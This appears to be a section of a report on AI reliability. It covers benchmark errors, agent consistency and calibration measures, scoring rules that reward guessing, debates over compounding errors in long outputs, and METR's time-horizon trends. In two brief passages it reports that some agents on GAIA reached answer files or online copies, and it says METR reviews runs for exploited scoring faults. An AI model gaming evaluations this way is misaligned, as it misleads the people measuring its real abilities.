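In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT ran several models on easy questions from 15 popular benchmarks and inspected those where a model's answer differed from the answer key. After they corrected or removed the faulty questions, leading models still made mistakes, including on primary-school arithmetic problems. Certain models regularly named the first of two events when asked which happened second.

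The group later cleaned the whole test section of GSM8K, which has 1,319 school word problems, removing 110 questions and correcting the answers to ten. On the original version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and Meta's Llama 405B each appeared to make 45 errors. On the cleaned version, Claude made two and Llama 17. The original scores therefore did not distinguish a model that was almost always right from one that failed about one question in 70. Most of the apparent errors came from flaws in the test, and these flaws had hidden the models' real errors.

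Newer models do much better on tests of this sort. GPT-4 could not reliably solve four versions of one puzzle about siblings, while GPT-6.2 Astra passed that kind of test on more than 90% of the questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam. It still fails a few easy questions, so difficulty predicts its errors only imperfectly, as it did for the models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

### Four dimensions and twelve measures

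Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear reactors ask more than how often a system works. Rabanser and colleagues adapted their questions into twelve measures for AI agents, grouped into four dimensions. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs of a task |
| | Choice of actions | The mix of action types in each run |
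| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls in each run |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without failing tools |
| | Environment | Accuracy with and without changed data formats and field names |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded and original instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
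| | Discrimination | Confidence after successes and after failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence and result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with and without a broken rule |
| | Harm | The severity of the violations that occur |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured by the Brier score. The average excludes safety because otherwise an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would get an excellent score.

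Outcome consistency is the measure closest to this report's narrow sense of reliability. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that either succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The first public version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers pointed out the error, and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 uses the correct formula.

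The researchers tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Their protocol calls for five runs per task, at temperature zero where the developer lets users set it. Users generally can't set it for reasoning models, so some of the variation between those models' runs may still come from random sampling. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each instruction. In a separate set of runs, tools were made to fail at random with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

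Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has risen steadily. On their results website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy across the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% for the least accurate agent to 80% for the most accurate, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales are hard to compare because an agent that fails almost every task is very consistent, so reliability starts high and has less room to grow. Between the least and most reliable agents, the shortfall from a perfect score falls by 58% for reliability and 70% for accuracy. By this measure reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

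**Consistency.** Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 on 26 tasks. These figures fit three runs per task rather than the five in the protocol, since 60.3% is 47 successes in 78 runs. With three runs, a task scores 1 if the results agree and 1/9 if they don't, so 0.795 means that 20 tasks had the same result every time and six had mixed results. GPT-5.2 therefore solved 18 or 19 of the tasks at least once, but only 12 or 13 on all three runs.

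Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost the same outcome consistency, 0.79, on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and it also had mixed results on six tasks. But its accuracy was 82.1% and, by the same arithmetic, it solved 18 or 19 tasks on every run. A business that needs every customer served would much prefer Gemini, whose pass^3 would be around 70%, against just under 50% for the other model. Their outcome consistency is almost equal because a task failed on every run scores as highly as one solved on every run. The claim that "reliability has barely improved" is therefore true of outcome consistency but not of pass^k.

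Agents tended to take similar kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs can differ more. On GAIA, they found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily with difficulty, depending on the model, rather than being lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, as one might expect if a model always solves the easiest tasks and never solves the hardest.

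Consistency varies greatly with the type of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has an overall consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, where there are many possible routes to an answer.

**Rewording.** Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Rewording the request hurt many of them more, which is odd, because a person would find a failed database call more disruptive than a politely rephrased question. Google's models on GAIA illustrate the range:

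| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 52.5% | 76.2% | 79.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Wording | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A wording score of 0.69 means that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its successes when the instructions were reworded. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. Rabanser and colleagues explain that on the airline tasks, a slightly misread request still leads to one of a few possible actions, while on GAIA it can lead an agent to run a completely different web search. The score would also fall if GPT-4o dropped a useful detail when rewording the instructions, which would be an error in the test rather than in the agent's work.

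**Calibration and discrimination.** The calibration score uses the confidence an agent reports, not its internal probabilities. An agent discriminates well if it reports more confidence after its successes than after its failures. Users deciding which answers to check need good discrimination. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration generally improved in newer models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but mostly got worse on GAIA, as the table shows for Gemini.

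The improvement in calibration is less encouraging than it sounds, since the score can rise simply because a model gets more tasks right while remaining certain of every answer. An agent that reported 100% confidence after every task would get a calibration score and a Brier score equal to its accuracy, and a discrimination score of 0.5. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash came very close to this pattern, with an accuracy of 80.8%, a calibration score of 0.81, a Brier score of 0.82 and a discrimination score of 0.52. The calibration and Brier scores therefore depend on accuracy, although they are meant to be separate from it.

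All these results come from two benchmarks, which are a narrow sample of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one kind of software for each benchmark. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between models means very little. Three runs per task also make an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.33 for outcome consistency with three runs and 0.2 with five, when the true value is zero.

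Some agents on GAIA could also reach a file containing the right answers, and others found copies online. The Princeton group fixed this for the final version. It reports that the general trend held after it made the fixes and added newer models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Those models are older than the GPT-6 generation, so the study does not establish how current models behave.

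Rabanser and colleagues obtained the confidence scores by asking the agent, because this is the only method available to ordinary users of most commercial models, which do not reveal their internal probabilities. A model may contain better information about its likely errors than its stated confidence reflects. For example, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before its final stage of training.

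### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a model said so whenever it was unsure, users could see the gaps in its knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that both training and scoring discourage models from admitting ignorance. They asked a leading openly downloadable model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

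Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training. A network can learn spelling or grammar from patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. The model has little chance to learn a birthday that appears only once in the training data, though it learns very well what a birthday looks like. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate of a model whose probabilities are well calibrated. If, for example, 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, such a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong when it has to produce one. This result is about arbitrary facts, so it doesn't apply to the sibling puzzle, where a simple rule gives the answer.

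Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however small the chance of being right, so a developer who selects models by benchmark score will select models that are good at guessing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

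Taking points away for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be, and choosing the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

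which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should not.

Some school competitions have long used a milder form of this rule. The AMC 10, on which GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, gives 1.5 points for each question left blank, so an empty answer sheet would have scored 37.5.

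OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini two points higher, even though the newer model is far less likely to mislead people. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer reverses the ranking, with o4-mini at −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini at −4.

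Wei Xing, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, replied in *The Conversation* that the proposal does not account for what customers want. Xing argued that if ChatGPT declined even 30% of questions, users would soon switch to a rival that answered more confidently, and that estimating uncertainty properly would also make each answer more expensive. Xing disputes the business case but not the arithmetic, and accepts that the objection applies less to firms that use agents for costly decisions.

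Rabanser and colleagues' results point to a different difficulty with penalizing wrong answers, which helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If an agent's discrimination score is near 0.5, raising its confidence threshold for answering would make it withhold correct answers about as often as wrong ones. Scoring rules that penalize wrong answers would give developers a reason to train models to recognize their likely errors, and some tests now use such rules. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining.

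## The argument that errors must multiply with length

A long answer gives a model more chances to go wrong than a short one. Some researchers draw the much stronger conclusion that a system that writes one token at a time can never be reliable over long outputs without a fundamental redesign. The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. It takes one line of algebra, and the dispute is about its premises.

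### LeCun's formula

Speaking at MIT, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, showed a slide with a tree of all possible token sequences. A smaller tree inside it contained the correct answers. Each time a model adds a token, there is some probability e that the token takes the text out of the smaller tree. If e is the same for every token and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

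P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, is correct 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time. Longer answers do much worse:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded on the slide that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The formula and both phrases were still in LeCun's Harvard talk the following March, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). In an interview that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". By September 2025, LeCun had added the words "assuming independence of errors" next to the formula but kept the conclusion (*SSL, JEPA, World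 Models and the Future of AI*; LeCun, 2025).

LeCun's proposed redesign would plan an answer before writing it. The system would search for an internal representation of an answer that meets its goals and safety constraints. In the MIT slides, an autoregressive model then turns this representation into text, still one token at a time, so LeCun's objection is mainly to choosing the content of an answer token by token.

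### The same algebra as a case for optimism

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used LeCun's assumptions to ask how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. They worked with steps instead of tokens. If p is the step accuracy, the chance of completing H steps without an error is p^H. Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives

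H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress. A model that completes 64-step tasks half the time needs to raise its step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5% to do the same with 128-step tasks. The next doubling takes only another 0.3 points. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while gains in step accuracy keep shrinking.

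LeCun holds the error rate constant and considers longer answers. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula, but they hold the success rate constant and consider what happens as the model improves. Which of them is right about the future depends on whether developers can keep reducing the error rate, and that can't be worked out from the formula.

In LeCun's interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman suggested that training might pull a model back towards the truth, since the truth should be well represented in its training data. LeCun answered that developers can train a model to respond well to perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, because people ask similar things. But he added that training can cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts, and that a prompt far enough outside that part will produce nonsense.

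This worry is serious, and it fits the finding that GPT-4 did worse when the right answer was improbable text. But it concerns unfamiliar prompts, which can cause an error at the first token. If LeCun is right, the error rate is close to zero on some questions and high on others, so no single value of e describes a model.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: errors are independent, their rate is constant, and a model never recovers from an error. Other critics also dispute the assumption that every token matters equally.

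### Whether errors are independent

Errors are independent if making one does not change the chance of making another. In practice they often share a cause, such as a misread question or a topic the model knows little about.

Suppose a model has no chance of error on half of its questions and a 2% chance per token on the other half. Its average error rate at the first token is 1%, as in LeCun's example. But it gets 57% of 100-token answers right, compared with 37% if every question had a 1% error rate per token. For 1,000-token answers, the figures are 50% and 0.004%. All of the model's errors are in the difficult half, so its answers to the easy half are correct at any length.

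A defender of LeCun can reply that correlation between errors improves the average but doesn't help anyone who asks a difficult question. For the difficult half of questions, only 13% of 100-token answers are correct, and that share still falls exponentially as answers get longer.

LeCun's argument can also do without independence. Let e₁ be the chance that the first token is a fatal error, e₂ the chance that the second is, given that the first was not, and so on. These are hazard rates, and the chance of a correct answer is exactly

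P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

however the errors depend on one another. In the example above, the hazard rate starts at 1% and drops to about 0.23% after 100 tokens, because most of the answers that are still correct by then are answers to easy questions. What the argument needs is a hazard rate that doesn't fall too fast.

In this formula, an answer fails at its first error, so later errors can't lower its chance of success any further. People often support LeCun's argument by pointing out that one error tends to cause others. That may well be true, but it matters only if the model could otherwise have recovered from the first error.

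### Whether the error rate is constant

If the hazard rate falls as the answer gets longer, the chance of a correct answer may not fall to zero. For example, if the rate starts at 1% and halves every 100 tokens, the chance levels off at about 24%, however long the answer gets. In general, the chance falls to zero only if some token is certain to be wrong or the hazard rates add up to infinity, as they do when the rate is constant or rising.

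There is some reason to expect the error rate per token to fall as a text gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a paper by Mikhail Arbuzov and colleagues, argues that most tokens become more predictable as the context grows. In a long computer program, for example, the variable names and data layout are undecided at the start, but after a few hundred lines the model can find them in the code already written.

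However, Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy on a simple running-total task fell as the task got longer, partly because the models' own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Showing that the error rate isn't constant is therefore not enough to refute LeCun, because if the rate rises with length, his formula underestimates how often long outputs fail.

The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of task. As a program or an essay gets longer, it constrains the next words more, which can make them easier to get right, but the hundredth number in a running total is no easier to add than the first. Whether the hazard rate rises or falls probably depends on the task, and a single curve for all long outputs would then be too high for some tasks and too low for others.

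### The few tokens that decide an answer

Many tokens carry almost no risk. After "the United States of", a competent model will write "America". *Beyond Exponential Decay* therefore divides an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, which hold the long-range structure together, and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on all others. A later paper, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the context.

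If 5% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key, and the error rate is 1% on those and zero on the others, the answer is correct 0.99^50 ≈ 61% of the time. LeCun's formula gives the same 61% when it uses the average error rate over all the tokens, which is 0.05%. The formula gives 0.004% for a 1% error rate on every token, but that average error rate is 20 times higher. If key tokens always make up 5% of the text, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. At 10,000 tokens, 500 are key and the chance is 0.7%.

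The paper's case also depends on its claim that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If it grew with the square root of the length, for example, an answer of 10,000 tokens would contain about three times as many key tokens as one of 1,000, instead of ten times as many. With 100 key tokens, the longer answer would be correct 37% of the time. The error rate on ordinary tokens must also keep falling towards zero as answers get longer. Even a constant rate of 0.01% would reduce the longer answer's chance of being correct from 37% to about 14%.

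How fast the number of key decisions grows surely depends on what the model is writing. A longer explanation of one idea may need few new decisions, but a multiplication with twice as many digits needs at least twice as many correct digits. The estimate of 5 to 10% doesn't show how fast the number grows, because it is a share of the text, and that share may shrink as the text gets longer.

Arbuzov and colleagues divide the key tokens further in *The Architecture of Errors*. They suppose that only some are hard, and that failures on the hard ones fall into a limited number of recurring kinds. If so, people who run a system for one purpose, such as reviewing contracts, could find the common kinds and fix each one. Letting the model run Python code, for instance, removes many arithmetic errors at once. They define their error rates as hazard rates, so they don't need to assume that errors are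 independent.

Arbuzov and colleagues draw their evidence that failures repeat from earlier studies. One sorted the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories and found that most fell into a few of them. In another, two types of error message accounted for 86% of 14 models' failures on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the two messages is AssertionError, which HumanEval's tests produce whenever a program runs but gives a wrong result. The two messages could therefore cover many different causes. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that published categories are only a rough guide to the underlying kinds of failure, and that the studies don't measure what share of key tokens is hard.

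They also re-examined the results most often cited as evidence of exponential decline. They argue that success in these cases falls mainly with the size of the calculation or the number of facts a model has to combine, rather than with the number of tokens. That is a good reason to stop measuring length in tokens, but they concede that reliability remains difficult wherever the number of hard decisions grows with the task.

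### Whether an error can be undone

A model can't erase a token, but it can write later that the token was wrong. If later text can correct earlier text, the chance of ending up wrong doesn't have to increase with every token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* reports that the writer Gwern made this objection to LeCun in 2023. In one example of such a correction, GPT-4 first stated a wrong total for a sum, then worked through the steps and got the right one.

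Miranda suggests a simple model of recovery with two states, on track and off track. Suppose that at each step, a system that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one that is off track has a 10% chance of getting back. After many steps, departures and returns balance. If x is the chance of being on track, then

0.01 × x = 0.10 × (1 − x)

which gives x = 0.10 / 0.11, or about 91%. A system that starts on track reaches this level within a few dozen steps and stays there however long it runs. The level depends on the ratio of the two chances, so even a low chance of recovery has a large effect over a long run:

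| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

A run that ends on track may still have gone wrong along the way. With a 10% chance of recovery at each step, a run of 1,000 steps goes off track about nine times, for ten steps on average. These errors do no harm in a chain of thought if the final answer is right, but they ruin a list of 1,000 moves that all have to be correct, so LeCun's original figure of 0.004% still applies there. Agents fall in between, since they can rewrite a faulty file but may not be able to take back a payment, like the one OpenAI's Operator made for the eggs.

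LeCun could reply that the formula already allows for this. On the slide, an error is a token that takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If that set includes answers in which the model makes a slip and then corrects it, the slip is not an error in LeCun's sense, and the premise that errors can't be undone is true by definition. But e is then the rate of fatal errors, which may be far lower than the rate of visible slips and is much harder to measure. A rate of 1% per token sounds plausible for slips, but the exponential collapse applies only to fatal errors, so the argument is much weaker once the two are distinguished.

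Results from reasoning models support the distinction. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, answered easy questions more consistently at its highest effort setting, where its chains of thought were much longer. If every extra token carried the same risk of a fatal error, the longer chains should have led to wrong answers more often. Some of the extra tokens evidently lower the risk by correcting or preventing mistakes.

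The two-state model, however, assumes that the chance of recovery is constant, though recovery may get harder the longer a language model has been off track. It also assumes that every error can be undone. Adding a 0.1% chance per step of an irreversible error would bring back exponential decline, at about a tenth of the original rate.

Miranda proposes testing the two accounts by collecting success rates at many lengths and seeing whether LeCun's curve or a model with recovery fits them better. Miranda is mainly interested in systems with a checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the Lean language, because a checker gives the language model external feedback when a step is wrong, so it can go back and try again. If recovery explained the data better, the important comparison would be between language models with and without a checker, and there would be less reason to abandon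 autoregressive models altogether.

### Small errors that build up to a threshold

*A model of errors in transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a different formula for long, repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as adding two numbers with many digits. At each step of an addition, a model needs only one digit from each number and the carry. Attention, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one, should ignore everything else.

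Raju and Netrapalli suppose that a real model's attention is slightly off, so that irrelevant digits also have a small influence on its output. These influences add up as the numbers get longer. While their total stays below a threshold, the right digit still has the highest score. The model writes that digit, and the small error disappears, much as rounding 6.98 to 7 removes a small inaccuracy. Once the total crosses the threshold, a wrong digit has the highest score and the model writes that instead.

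For a task of length c, such as the number of digits, the formula for accuracy is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1) e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. The formula has two parameters, and both depend on the model and the prompt. The noise level is r, and rc² is the average squared error divided by the square of the threshold. The other parameter, q, is the number of directions in which the error can point, which roughly corresponds to how many wrong tokens are plausible at each step. The formula assumes that the error in each direction follows a bell curve.

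When q = 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²))

The table below uses r = 0.0001, so the typical error reaches the threshold at a length of 100. The last column shows LeCun's curve, with an error rate chosen so that the two curves agree at that length.

| Length | Threshold formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
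| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

With a threshold, accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then falls steeply. On very long tasks, it declines more slowly than exponentially, and doubling the length divides accuracy by about four. If errors were independent, doubling the length would square the accuracy, so 1% would become 0.01%.

The difference matters most to people who need high reliability. Both models succeed on 63% of 100-step tasks, but a user who requires 99% success could trust the threshold model with tasks of up to about 46 steps, and a model with independent errors with only two. Testing a model only at lengths where it often fails therefore shows little about how reliable it is on shorter tasks.

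Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using 200,000 different prompts. The tasks were:

- reversing a list
- a chain of multiplications and additions
- choosing numbers from a list, no two of them adjacent, to get the largest sum
- the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves disks between pegs
- ordinary addition
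- addition by a prescribed method
- binary addition
- multiplying a fixed four-digit number by numbers of increasing length

They adjusted r and q to fit the results for each task and model. The curve matched nearly all the results well, though Flash, for example, did worse than predicted on short lists. They report that the independent-error formula does not fit the data well. For the chain of calculations, their fitted values of r imply that the typical error reaches the threshold after about 45 steps for DeepSeek R1, 102 for Flash and 132 for Pro.

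The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, so no single pair of parameters could describe its results. They then told the models to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, and avoided the word "addition" so as not to prompt a method the models had already learned. With these instructions, Pro's results followed the formula's curve. This supports their explanation, but it also shows the formula can fail on a task as simple as addition when the prompt doesn't specify a method.

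The tests are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for its cause. Raju and Netrapalli inferred the attention errors from the models' answers rather than measuring them inside a network. A curve with two adjustable parameters can also fit more kinds of data than LeCun's, which has one. And a second version of their formula fits about equally well. The version above has c² because it assumes the small influences all push in the same direction, so the total error grows in proportion to length. The second version assumes they are unrelated and partly cancel out, which changes c² to c.

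Raju and Netrapalli chose between the versions by looking at q. Each result in the chain of calculations is a whole number from −9 to 9, so there are at most 19 plausible answers at each step. For Flash, the version with c² gives a q of about 14, which makes sense as a count of competing answers, while the version with c gives 53, which is too high. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that q counts competing answers.

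They also tried to reduce the errors by labelling each digit with its position, which should help if the model attends to the wrong digits because those in a long number look alike. They told Flash to write the numbers in a multiplication as polynomials, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and the power of x marks each digit's position. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than before, and more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

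## How success falls as tasks get longer

Choosing between these formulas requires data on success at many task lengths. For agents, the best-known data come from METR, which estimated time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 and about four minutes for GPT-4. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, rather than by tokens or steps, so fixing a bug and training a small neural network can be placed on the same scale.

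### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them after asking them to finish each task as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian say there are typically four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour. For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, it used an expert's estimate.

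An agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers check runs in which the agent may have cheated, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A better agent has a higher α, and β is how much the log odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero. At 80% the odds are four to one, so the right-hand side equals ln 4, and the 50% horizon is 2^(ln 4 / β) times as long as the 80% horizon. With β = 0.6, that ratio is about five, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on about 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks.

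A ten-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for ten hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task.

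### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. On the expanded set, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. Counting only from 2024, they had doubled every 89 days. Much of this apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed.

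Long tasks are scarce in the new set, which had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from under three hours to about twelve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals widen because the best agents now solve nearly every task in the set, so the position of the curve depends on a handful of very long ones.

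METR has since added harder tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Comparing this with February's 12 hours is a poor check on the doubling time, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the February one is very uncertain. The increase is little more than one doubling, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would give two and a half over that period.

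The update also included work that no program can score, and the agents did worse on it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

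The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28 to 47% because it increased the estimated human times.

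An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor does not affect the growth rate, but an error factor that grows with task length would. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which would make the horizons of recent agents too low compared with those of older ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without further data from METR.

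### The gap between 50% and 80%

An agent that fails half the time is little use for most jobs, so the 80% horizon matters more to users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR's original figures for GPT-5 were two hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Its first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were 14 and a half hours and just over one hour. The ratio between the two horizons rose from about four to more than five and then to about 14.

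Newer agents seem able to attempt much longer tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, but this pattern may be partly noise. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the figures for Opus 4.6 were provisional, and the slope of an agent's curve is hard to estimate when the agent fails few tasks. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method, which gives each agent its own slope, with a version in which all agents share one. The shared-slope version predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. In that version, the ratio between the horizons is the same for every agent. Its better predictions suggest that separate slopes exaggerate the differences between agents, though they don't prove that the ratio is constant.

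### A constant chance of failure

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. Then its success rate falls exponentially:

p = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and the horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time.

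Given the 50% horizon, the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times as long, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord judged that the exponential curve, with one adjustable parameter, fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve, with two, but had not made a formal statistical comparison.

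Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. If so, agents must be poor at recovering from mistakes, because an agent that recovered could still complete the task.

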